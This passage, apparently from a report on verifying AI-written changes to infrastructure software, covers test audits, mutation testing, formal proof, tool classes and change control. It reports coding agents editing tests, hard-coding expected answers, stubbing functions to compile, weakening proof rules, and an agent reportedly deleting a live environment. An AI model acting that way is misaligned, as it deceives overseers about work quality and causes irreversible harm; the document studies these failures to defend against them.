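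Tests that people write can also be wrong. SWE-bench is a collection of programming tasks from open-source projects, and AI-written solutions are judged by each project's own tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks, then kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found seriously flawed tests or descriptions in 59.4 per cent of them.

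In 35.5 per cent of the 138 tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole collection. But it amounts to 82 tasks, or at least 16 per cent of the 500, even after the earlier expert review.

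A test that rejects correct work wastes time, but for infrastructure a test that accepts faulty work is worse. OpenAI found such tests in SWE-bench Pro, a newer collection that it had recommended as a replacement. Later in 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the collection's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. For 9.4 per cent of all tasks, engineers most often chose weak tests, which could let an incomplete solution pass, as the main problem. A review that relied more on AI agents put the figure at 4.1 per cent.

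The engineers examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so other tasks may have weak tests too. These tests came from open-source projects, where developers often write them to check one particular change. A bank's tests may be better or worse, but the audits are a good reason to check them before using them to decide whether an AI-written change goes live.

### Measuring a test suite

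Companies often measure a test suite by its coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute. But a test can execute a line without checking whether it is right. Mutation testing addresses this by making many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate error, and running the tests on every copy. The share of errors the tests detect shows how sensitive the suite is.

Suppose a program stops a pump when the water level is at least 4 metres, and its test suite has one test at 3 metres and one at 6. Together, the two tests execute every line of the program.

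| Deliberate error | Tests at 3 and 6 metres | With a third test at 4 metres |
|---|---|---|
| The pump never stops | Detected | Detected |
| The pump stops only above 4 metres | Missed | Detected |
| The pump stops at 5 metres | Missed | Detected |

The original suite has full coverage but detects only one of the three errors. Adding one test at the limit detects the other two. Engineers can apply the same method to data, for example by raising one limit at a time in a copy of a railway's speed-limit table and checking whether any test fails.

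Mutation testing takes a lot of computing time, because the tests have to run on every altered copy of the program. Engineers can reduce this by altering only the parts of the program that a change affects. They also have to discard deliberate errors that do not change the program's behaviour, since no test can detect them. More seriously, the method alters what is already in the program, so it may not reveal that something is missing. The signalling software on Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan line lacked a record of conflict zones, and small alterations to the existing code might not have revealed this.

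### Tests for AI-written changes

A language model that writes both a program and its tests can build the same misunderstanding into both, and mutation testing does not solve this problem. If both use 5 metres instead of 4 as the limit at which a pump should stop, the tests can detect every small change to that limit and still pass the faulty program.

A coding agent can also make a test pass without doing the work. It might edit the test, mark it to be skipped, or write code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. For example, a fee program could return the 4.31 euros that a test expects for a payment of 1,234 euros but calculate every other fee wrongly. Artificial Analysis dropped the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models took a similar shortcut by copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's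 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Acceptance tests, which decide whether a company accepts a change, therefore need a separate owner. That person or team should write them from the requirements, store them where the coding agent cannot alter them and run them on the finished change. Hiding some of the tests from the agent also helps, but hidden tests lose their value if the agent repeatedly receives details of each failure, because it can then fit its code to them. If the agent finds a test that seems faulty, it should report it and let the owner decide.

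### The Bun port

An existing test suite made possible one of the largest documented AI translations of a program. Bun is a tool for building and running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he had an interest in presenting the project well, but *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) also describes many of the mistakes in detail.

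The original program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the busiest times. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices, and estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year.

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript and did not depend on the language of the program itself, so they could check both versions. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million checks. In the first full runs, 972 test files failed. Sumner accepted the new code into the main project only after he had confirmed that the tests were really running and every test had passed on all six platforms, with none deleted or skipped.

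The translation shows why a successful build proves little. When Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced some difficult functions with empty placeholders. The compiler accepted the placeholders, although a test that called one should fail. Sumner then told the separate copies of Claude reviewing the changes to reject workarounds that needed long explanations, and the agents stopped doing this within hours.

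The new version passed every test but still had 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. One came from an instruction that the original program ran inside an internal check. Rust removes such checks from the version that users install, so the instruction was removed too. The development version still worked, so tests on that version could not have revealed the error. Another regression came from a temporary value of 64 that the translation left where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

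One of Bun's tests also wrongly rejected an improvement. The test required an error when Bun read a file with 25,000 nested levels, because the old version ran out of a certain kind of memory. The new version needed less of it and read the file successfully, so it failed.

Nineteen regressions is a small number for a program of this size, but it includes only those that somebody has found. The team continued to look for errors after the translation, partly by feeding generated inputs to Bun's file readers. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes. In a July post, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the Rust version was already running on millions of devices as part of Anthropic's Claude Code, although Bun had not yet put it into a regular release.

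The web browser project Ladybird also used AI to translate part of its code into Rust. Willison reports that it started with its JavaScript engine, which was relatively self-contained and had extensive tests. Both projects were therefore unusually well suited to regression testing. A bank with an undocumented COBOL program and few tests would have to build an extensive test suite before it could expect comparable results.

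### How many failure-free tests are enough

A program gives the same result whenever it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs in the same order. We can still assign it a probability of failure, because chance affects which inputs arrive. If tests are independent and each has a probability *p* of failure, the probability that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Engineers often want 95 per cent confidence. They look for the value of *p* at which a run of *n* passes would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

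(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, for example, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the program fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs.

The same calculation works for hours of operation. The upper limit for safety integrity level (SIL) 4 is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. To show that a system fails less often than that, engineers need about 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years, of operation without a dangerous failure. The table gives the time needed for each SIL.

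| Level | Failure-free hours needed | One system | 1,000 systems at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| SIL 2 | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| SIL 3 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |

If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the time needed to demonstrate SIL 4 rises to about 54,000 years. The tests must also resemble real use. A thousand identical computers given the same inputs provide no more evidence about the software than one.

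In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined several possible ways around this limit. One was to test a program, correct each error and predict future reliability from the rate of improvement. They applied this method to a program whose failure probability had dropped from 98 per cent per input to less than 0.1 per cent after a few corrections. Engineers would have had to remove 23 errors to reach a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and finding the last error would have taken an average of 340,000 years.

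Progress slows because the errors that cause frequent failures usually appear first. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe a command and control system whose total testing time had to increase 3.6 times for its average time between failures to slightly more than double, from 490 to 1,054 time units.

Using separately written programs does not remove the limit either. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote on each result, so that the system fails only if at least two are wrong. Suppose each program fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who assumed that the programs fail independently would calculate about three system failures in 100 million hours, but the true number would be about 1,000.

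Faster testing helps some systems much more than others. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a program that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing to meet their target. If it received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, 1.3 years would be enough. Faster testing could therefore help with an emergency shutdown function that seldom has to act. But systems that rarely receive inputs often take longer to process each one, and every result also has to be checked.

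Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that faster computers had since made very large numbers of simulated tests practical. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the oracle are correct. An oracle that always accepts a particular wrong answer will still accept it after 300 million simulated hours. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea that one numerical limit applies to all software, since a short protection program is much easier to test than an air traffic control system.

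Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is somewhat more optimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. Formal proof can avoid this limit for rules that engineers can state exactly, because it covers every permitted input at once.

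### What the old version's record supports

A long record of safe operation may not reduce the testing that a small change needs, because the record comes from the old version. Suppose 500 identical interlockings have run for 20 years without a dangerous software failure. From those 10,000 years of combined operation, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that such failures occur less than once in about 3,300 years per interlocking. If all 500 receive a software update and then run safely for a month, engineers can conclude from the new version's own record, at the same confidence level, only that such failures occur less than once in about 14 years per interlocking.

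The old version's record does not automatically apply to the update, though treating the update as a new program may be too pessimistic. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an unsuccessful correction can reduce reliability by any amount. Even if the change removes a known error, engineers need separate evidence that it has not introduced a worse one.

The old record can still count for any part of the system that impact analysis shows the change cannot affect. For instance, a new colour on a maintenance screen should not reduce confidence in a signalling program that runs on a separate computer and receives nothing from the screen. The argument fails if the two are not actually separate, or if the change creates conditions the old program never ran under. The second problem occurred when the Bank of England deleted a CHAPS member and exposed defects that had been present for months or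 longer.

Comparing the new program's results directly with the old program's can make more of the old program's record usable as evidence for the new one. If the new program gives a wrong result, either the old program would also have been wrong or the two results differ. The new program's probability of error is therefore at most the old program's plus the probability that their results differ.

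Suppose a bank gives both programs ten million representative payments and finds no differences. By the 3/*n* rule, it can be 95 per cent confident that they differ on fewer than 3 payments in 10 million. If the bank handles 500,000 payments a day, there could still be about one new error a week. The bank could probably find and correct errors at that rate. A railway could not accept wrong-side failures that often. To show that it met the SIL 4 limit by comparing the programs, it would again need about 300 million hours without a difference.

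The choice of payments matters as much as their number. Ten million payments from an ordinary week in March would not test the year-end interest calculation or the handling of 29 February. If the change is meant to alter how the bank calculates a fee, the old program's output cannot show whether the new fee is right, so somebody has to work out the expected results from the new rule.

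## Formal proof and evidence about the tools

A formal proof is a machine-checked demonstration that code or data satisfies a stated mathematical rule. Unlike a test suite, it covers every input the rule applies to, including ones nobody thought to test. It is attractive for AI-written changes because engineers can check the result without knowing how the model produced it.

### A rule about balises

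Engineers install balises, the transponders between the rails, in groups. Two balises of the same group on the same track segment must lie at least 5 metres apart. As a formula, the rule is:

For all *a*, *b*: if *a* ≠ *b* and group(*a*) = group(*b*) and segment(*a*) = segment(*b*), then |position(*a*) − position(*b*)| ≥ 5

Here *a* and *b* are any two balises, and each position is the distance in metres from the start of the segment.

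| Positions of two balises in one group | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200.0 m and 1,206.0 m | 6.0 m | Satisfies the rule |
| 1,340.0 m and 1,343.5 m | 3.5 m | Counter-example |

A line has a limited number of balises, so a program called a solver can apply the formula to every pair in the data. It reports any pair that breaks the rule as a counter-example, so the engineer knows what to correct.

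Program code usually has too many possible inputs to check one by one, so a proof has to reason about them in general. Suppose a function receives a requested speed and a speed limit, and returns the smaller of the two. The rule is that the result never exceeds the limit. If the requested speed is at or below the limit, the function returns the requested speed, which satisfies the rule. If the requested speed is higher, the function returns the limit, which also satisfies the rule. These two cases cover every possible pair of numbers.

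Small details of a formula determine which cases it covers. The balise rule applies only within one segment, so two balises 2 metres apart pass the check if a segment boundary lies between them. If someone shortened the check to compare only pairs in which *a* lies before *b*, the solver would also skip two balises recorded at the same position.

### CLEARSY's use of Claude

The balise rule comes from a project at the French company CLEARSY, which Lecomte and Germain described in July 2026. Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafted formal rules for ETCS track data and helped write the parsers, which convert the data into a form the solver can read. The solver applies the rules, and engineers review every draft before accepting it.

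The team listed 147 rules from four of the European specifications for ETCS. The solver can check only 43 of them with the track data available.

| Subject of the rules | Number | Can the solver check them? |
|---|---|---|
| Track layout and distances | 43 | Yes |
| Content of balise messages | 45 | No, this needs a fuller message decoder |
| Behaviour of the onboard computer | 30 | No, this needs a simulated onboard computer |
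| Operating procedures and national settings | 19 | No, this needs information from outside the track data |
| Encoding of messages | 10 | No, this needs checks on individual bits |

By July the project had formalised 22 of the 43, or 15 per cent of the full list. It had yet to formalise others, including checks on balises in different segments. The project also had 60 rules of its own, mostly to find data that the company's ETCS simulator would reject or could interpret in more than one way.

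The team tested 42 rules on a dataset with deliberate errors. The solver found violations of seven rules, each matching one of those errors. It found no violations of another 28, and the remaining seven had nothing to check because the dataset lacked the relevant equipment. The solver reports rules with nothing to check separately, which prevents an engineer from mistaking them for passes. The run took about five minutes. The team had also run three rules on a simulator database for a single-track line with six balises and found no violations.

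CLEARSY has not yet measured how often reviewers reject Claude's drafts or how long the reviews take. It also has not yet run all 82 rules on its three main simulator databases, which contain demonstration data rather than data from a customer's railway. So there is no evidence yet that this method is faster or safer than having engineers write the rules.

The project recorded some of Claude's mistakes. Claude confused positions within a segment with positions on the whole network, and some of its balise-distance rules did not match the specification exactly. Some early distance rules used the wrong units. The solver works in hundredths of a metre, so a 5-metre minimum written as 5 instead of 500 would accept balises 5 centimetres apart.

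In the best-documented case, the simulator rejected a track scenario that Claude had written because Claude had left out a step that calculates checksums. This kept an invalid file out of the project, but a scenario with a wrong speed limit and a correct checksum could have loaded. The project's rule that speed limits must be positive would not detect a limit that is too high.

The parsers are another weak point, because nobody has certified them. If a parser drops a balise, the solver never receives it and may report that the data satisfy every rule. The team has 324 automatic tests that read files and write them out again, but these tests can miss a mistake that the reading and writing programs share.

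### The FORGE pipeline

FORGE, which Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) presented in June, applies formal proof to AI-written code. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a controller in Java, and other programs convert it into a model of the controller's operating modes and the transitions between them. Three proof tools then check this model. Dafny checks the conditions on each transition, FDR4 looks for situations where the controller gets stuck, and Isabelle proves properties of the model as a whole. When a check fails, Claude receives an explanation and corrects the code.

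Wei and colleagues tried this on three controllers that other researchers had designed.

| Controller | Requirements | Lines of Java | Passed at the first attempt | Passed within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot | 23 | 221 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| Safety controller of an underwater vehicle | 51 | 613 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| Robot that locates chemical leaks | 81 | 618 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 |

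In another 15 runs, Claude received compilation and conversion errors but not the proof tools' results. All 15 final programs failed at least one proof tool, which is good evidence that the proof results caused the improvement.

The first-attempt failures are less alarming than they look. Eleven of the 30 programs did not compile, which a developer would have noticed immediately. All ten ground-robot programs used a name that clashed with a reserved word in the proof tools, a clash that need not affect the robot's behaviour. In another case, Isabelle rejected a final mode with no exit. The mode was harmless in the Java program, but Claude had to add an idle step to complete the proof.

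An early version of FORGE gave the proof tools some statements that consisted only of the word "true", so those statements passed whatever the program did. Wei and colleagues replaced them and added a check for similar cases. FORGE generates the Dafny conditions from the Java code, so a misunderstood requirement could appear in both. FORGE's separate requirements check can find a requirement that the code omits, but not one that the code implements wrongly. Nobody has yet proved that the converted model always behaves like the original Java.

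### How often models produce verified code

Formal proofs have traditionally required specialists, so language models could make them much cheaper. Success rates depend on how much of the work the model has to do. In the DafnyBench benchmark, the model is given programs without the hints that a proof tool needs and has to restore those hints. The best score rose from about 68 to 89 per cent, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

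Models do worse when they also have to write the program. *AlgoVeri* (February 2026), a comparison on classical algorithms, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded on 43 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a programming language and proof tool. Its success rate was only 12 per cent in each of two other languages, Verus and Lean. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) reports that the best published result on the end-to-end tasks in another benchmark, VeriContest, is 5.5 per cent.

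Larger projects are also harder because their proofs depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 43 multi-module projects, with up to 90 minutes for each. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting proved 87 per cent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight, though it was often still writing proofs when time ran out. Both models now have successors, so current rates are probably higher.

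A partly verified project may still contain a serious defect. If a signalling program has been proved to satisfy 99 of 100 required properties, the remaining one may be the rule that keeps two trains apart. For a similar reason, Ye and colleagues counted a project as complete only if it was fully proved.

Even a complete proof does not cover a program's speed unless the rule being proved includes it. In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI system verified 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programs. When the experimenters converted these 52 to Python and ran them on ordinary tests, only six passed, while 44 took too long and two used too much memory. An interlocking or a protection relay has to respond in time as well as correctly, so its engineers need separate evidence about timing.

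### Using mathematical tools to find defects

Mathematical tools can also search for defects without proving that a whole program is correct. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced such a service at the end of November. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) claims that the service's combination of language models and automated reasoning found more than 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects. AWS offers the service to a limited number of customers, so it has a commercial interest in this figure. CNA's *Amazon's AWS unveils new software bugfinder at annual conference* also attributes the figure to AWS.

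The method suits systems in which several computers exchange messages. Brooker cites Paxos, a procedure by which computers agree on a value. With three machines, a single round can take place in more than 90,000 orders, far more than a person could consider. AWS says the bugs tend to be in code that handles errors and failures. The defect in Hong Kong's third signalling computer was in such code. But a count of bugs found does not show how many remain, so it cannot replace a proof.

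AI searches for bugs can depend heavily on knowing which rule the code is supposed to obey. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs in older versions of open-source software. It found eight when it wrote informal correctness proofs from the source code alone, and all 21 when researchers also told it the rule. Stating the rule also improved ordinary AI code review from 11 to 20. Some newer models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing the code, so memory may have helped, but it does not easily explain the large gain from stating the rule.

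### The specification gap

A proof tool checks a program against its formal specification, the rules that the program must satisfy. It cannot check whether the specification expresses what people wanted. *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

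The same problem affects the speed function above. A program that always returns zero never exceeds the limit, but the train never moves. A better specification would also require the function to return the requested speed whenever that speed is within the limit.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 500 real programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 first worked without a specification and passed the hidden tests on 85 per cent of tasks. That figure dropped to 58 per cent after AI auditors searched for inputs on which its solution and the correct one behaved differently.

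Asking Claude to write its own specification and prove its code against it did not improve its results, and it still passed the tests on about 85 per cent of tasks. With a correct formal specification, its average rose to 95 per cent, and nearly all of those solutions also passed the formal check. With a correct specification in structured English, it passed the tests at a similar rate, 98 per cent, but only 80 per cent passed the audit.

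The gain from a correct specification is partly artificial, because the system that prepared the specifications could see the correct solutions. A bank or railway planning a new change has no solution to work from. Ma and colleagues therefore also had Claude write specifications without seeing the solution, and only 56 per cent passed their audit. Most of the rejected specifications described some of the affected functions correctly but left out others.

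Models do much better on small, self-contained tasks. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), a specification generator matched the written description in 97.4 per cent of cases. Infrastructure changes are closer to Ma and colleagues' tasks, because they must fit into large existing programs and often start from a vague request. Omissions appear in smaller tasks too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found that when Claude's specifications had the wrong meaning, they more often lacked a condition than contained an incorrect one.

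A model may also weaken the rule it has to prove. In one *LiveFMBench* (2026) example, a program had to show that every number in a list was zero. The model changed the rule to allow ones as well, and the proof tool accepted the result. Engineers can prevent this by storing the rules where the model cannot edit them, as they would with acceptance tests.

*claimcheck* offers a way to find specifications that are too weak. One model translates the formal specification into plain English without seeing the original request, so it cannot fill in missing requirements from the request. Someone then compares the translation with the request. Even an engineer who cannot read formal notation could do this, and might notice, for example, that a sorting rule does not require the output to contain the original items.

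### Tool classes and language models

Safety standards also require evidence about the tools that engineers use. The railway standard EN 50128, its successor EN 50716 and the general standard IEC 61508 divide tools into three classes, T1 to T3, according to the harm a faulty tool could do. *Making ProB compatible with SWI-Prolog* (2022) quotes the EN 50128 definitions of T2 and T3.

| Class | Effect of the tool | Conventional example | Possible use of a language model |
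|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Its output does not contribute to the executable code or data | Text editor | Summarising a design meeting |
| T2 | An error may hide a defect but cannot directly create one | Test program | Drafting tests or formal rules |
| T3 | Its output contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code or data | Compiler | Drafting control code or a route table |

A language model's tool class depends on its task. When Claude drafts rules for checking track data, its errors can hide a defect, which corresponds to T2. When it writes an interlocking's code, it acts as a T3 tool because it chooses code that ends up in the product. This makes it hard for a supplier to argue that a coding assistant is only an advanced text editor, even if an engineer approves every line.

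Engineers can respond to the risk of a faulty tool by checking everything it produces or by qualifying it, which means collecting evidence that it is reliable enough for a particular use. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) explains these options for cars and aircraft. The evidence may include a description of the tool's functions, its permitted uses, its error messages and its test results.

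A compiler suits this approach because it has a defined input language and a fixed version normally behaves the same way each time. A coding model accepts almost any request and can write a different program each time it receives the same request. In the FORGE experiments, repeated runs of the same task failed different combinations of checks. The provider may also replace the model, and evidence about the old version might not apply to the new one.

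A company could run a fixed copy of a model on its own computers and make it give the same answer to the same request. This would make investigations easier, but a slightly different request might still produce a very different program. Statistical testing helps little, because even thousands of error-free drafts would be far too little evidence to support a SIL 4 claim on their own.

Checking each output avoids much of this problem. Finding two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can quickly check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Similarly, a language model may need hours and many failed attempts to find a proof, but a much simpler program can check every step of the result. If the checker is sound, engineers do not need to trust the model that found the proof.

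Engineers still need to trust the checker. CLEARSY's solver, which uses a program called ProB, has T2 certification. *Who watches the watchers* (Bendisposto, Krings and Leuschel, 2014) explains that ProB would need a second set of tools to qualify for T3. The *SWI-Prolog* project pursued this by making ProB run on a second implementation of its programming language, so that engineers could compare the outputs and use them only if they matched. Comparing the outputs of two language models is harder, because two correct programs can look completely different and both models can make the same error.

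The standards give little specific guidance on language models. According to *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020), EN 50128 mentions AI only for predicting and correcting faults and planning maintenance, and only in systems below safety integrity level (SIL) 1. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers the use of AI to develop safety functions but sets no binding requirements. The standards are clearer about formal methods. Lecomte and Germain note that EN 50716 highly recommends them at every SIL, whereas EN 50128 did so only at the higher levels.

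### Whether proof would have caught the Cambrian fault

A proof also depends on a model of everything around the program. Ma and colleagues, for example, wrote down what each existing function used by the new code was supposed to do, tested these assumptions with generated inputs, and then treated them as true without verifying every function. If a payment program assumes that a database returns every unpaid instruction, but the database returns only the first 1,000, the proof remains valid but some payments are never sent.

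The loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line is a useful test of this limit. CLEARSY's data rules would not have caught it, because staff had entered the restrictions correctly and the computers lost them later. A proof would have had to cover how the system behaved over time. A suitable rule might be that no train receives a movement authority unless the radio block centre holds every restriction in force. A proof tool could then have found this counter-example:

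| Event | Restrictions in the radio block centre | Restrictions on the signallers' screen |
|---|---|---|
| Normal service | 7 | 7 |
| The radio block centre restarts | 0 | 7 |
| The server fails to reload the restrictions | 0 | 7 |
| Signallers compare the screen with their printed list | 0 | 7 |
| A train receives a movement authority | 0 | 7 |

The tool would have found this sequence only if engineers had modelled the server as able to stop reloading restrictions while the screen still displayed them. If they had assumed that the server always worked, the proof would have succeeded and trains would still have run without the restrictions. The designers had overlooked this failure in their requirements and hazard analysis, so they would probably have left it out of the proof too.

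Attempting the proof might still have helped. To rely on the signallers' comparison, engineers would have had to state that the screen and the reloading function got their information by separate routes. The safety assessor could then have checked this assumption against the server's design and found that it was false.

An omission of this kind is a particular concern if a language model writes the specification, because leaving out part of the required behaviour was the most common fault in Ma and colleagues' audit. Engineers who know how the equipment fails therefore need to decide which failures the proof must cover, even if a model writes both the code and the proof.

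## Change control

A proof or a set of passed tests applies to one version of a program. If somebody edits the program afterwards, or installs it on only some of the computers, the evidence no longer applies to everything that is running. Change control is how a company requests, assesses, tests, approves and releases a change and, if necessary, withdraws it. Companies used it long before language models existed, and an AI-written change can go through the same steps, but several of them need extra care.

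### One change from request to withdrawal

Suppose a water company has 40 pumping stations, each with a tank and two pumps. The second pump starts when the water falls below 1.5 metres. After a dry summer, the company wants it to start at 2 metres, and an engineer asks a coding agent to change the PLC program.

The request gives the reason for the change, the old and new levels, and what must stay the same, such as the delay between pump starts. The company should also record the model and version that drafted the change, its instructions and the files it could read. If that version turns out to mix up two kinds of timer, the company can use these records to find every other change it drafted, although they are not enough to reproduce a change exactly.

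Next, engineers assess what the change could affect. An earlier start means both pumps will run together more often. At ten stations, the backup generator can power only one pump, so the new program could overload it during a power cut. The agent's change did not account for this because the generators do not appear in the PLC program. The engineers add a condition that keeps the second pump off at those stations while they run on backup power.

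Before testing, the company stores a copy of the agent's output that nobody can edit and calculates the copy's hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the file changes. A separate tester then runs the acceptance tests on that copy. If the agent later tidies a line, the hash no longer matches and the tester has to start again. Without this copy, the company might test one version and release another that the model wrote from the same request.

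The approver reads the impact assessment and the test results and decides whether the change may go live. The approver should not be the author of the change. When a language model writes the change, this also rules out the engineer who instructed it, because that engineer decided what to ask for and what to leave out, and would probably miss a misunderstanding in their own request. A second language model is not an independent approver either, because models often make the same errors.

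The company installs the new program at one station, then at five more, and finally at the other 34. The agent should not have the passwords or keys to alter a working PLC, so that its mistakes cannot directly stop a pump. A small release program can hold them instead, install only a file whose hash matches the approved copy, and read the file back from every PLC afterwards.

The first station has to run long enough for the new behaviour to occur. If its tank stays above 2 metres all week, that week provides no evidence about the earlier start. Staff should decide beforehand which measurements count as a failure, such as more than six pump starts an hour, and who may halt the release.

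Staff withdraw the change by reinstalling the previous version. The agent may suggest a quick repair instead, but a repair is a new change that needs its own test and approval, even if an emergency procedure shortens them. Reinstalling the old version can also do harm, as it did at Knight Capital.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, which sends customers' orders to stock exchanges, sent millions of orders that nobody had asked for, and the company lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a software release that was not installed on one computer. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

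The router divided each large order into smaller ones. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it from sending small orders once they had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a marker on an order that tells the router which function to run. From 27 July, Knight installed the code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed that Power Peg was still on the missed server.

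The staged release could not reveal the mistake, because the exchange's programme did not start until 1 August. That morning, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight missed several chances to prevent or limit the loss. From 08:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 09:30. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop the router. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, and it fell behind when trading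 was heavy.

While the router was still sending orders, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that worked. Power Peg then ran on those servers too, which made the problem worse. The previous version was safe only if no order carried the reused flag, so staff needed to stop those orders before restoring it.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the loss. This seems right, because comparing the program's hash on all eight servers would have exposed the missed one within seconds. Reusing an old flag made the omission far more dangerous. With a new flag, the server still running the old code would probably have rejected the orders or ignored the flag. A coding agent might well reuse an existing flag to keep a change small, and a reviewer who reads only the new code would not learn what the flag does in the old version.

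Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using data from a weekend recovery test after trading began on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Amazon's incidents and the disputed approval rule

Amazon's recent incidents involved AI tools, but the company and the press disagree about whether AI caused them. In December 2025, a service that shows customers their AWS spending failed in one region for 13 hours, affecting parts of mainland China. Jacobs's *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes without human intervention, and that it deleted and recreated the service's environment.

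Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It added that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. According to Jacobs, three employees also described an earlier outage involving Amazon's Q Developer chatbot, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

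The two accounts of the December failure are largely compatible. The engineer's permissions were broader than expected, and a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. But the permissions explain only why the deletion was possible, not why anyone or anything chose to do it. If the agent had lacked credentials for the live system, it would have had to propose the deletion, and a reviewer could have refused. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

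A second dispute began in March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* summarises a Financial Times report on an internal briefing. The briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each could affect many systems or customers, and linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes". According to the report, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted code changes. Fortune (2026) noted that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and that someone had deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting.

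Fortune (2026) reported that such an approval rule exists, but Amazon denied it the next day. Amazon stated in a published correction that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* quotes Amazon as explaining that its systems had let a user error have "broader impact than it should have".

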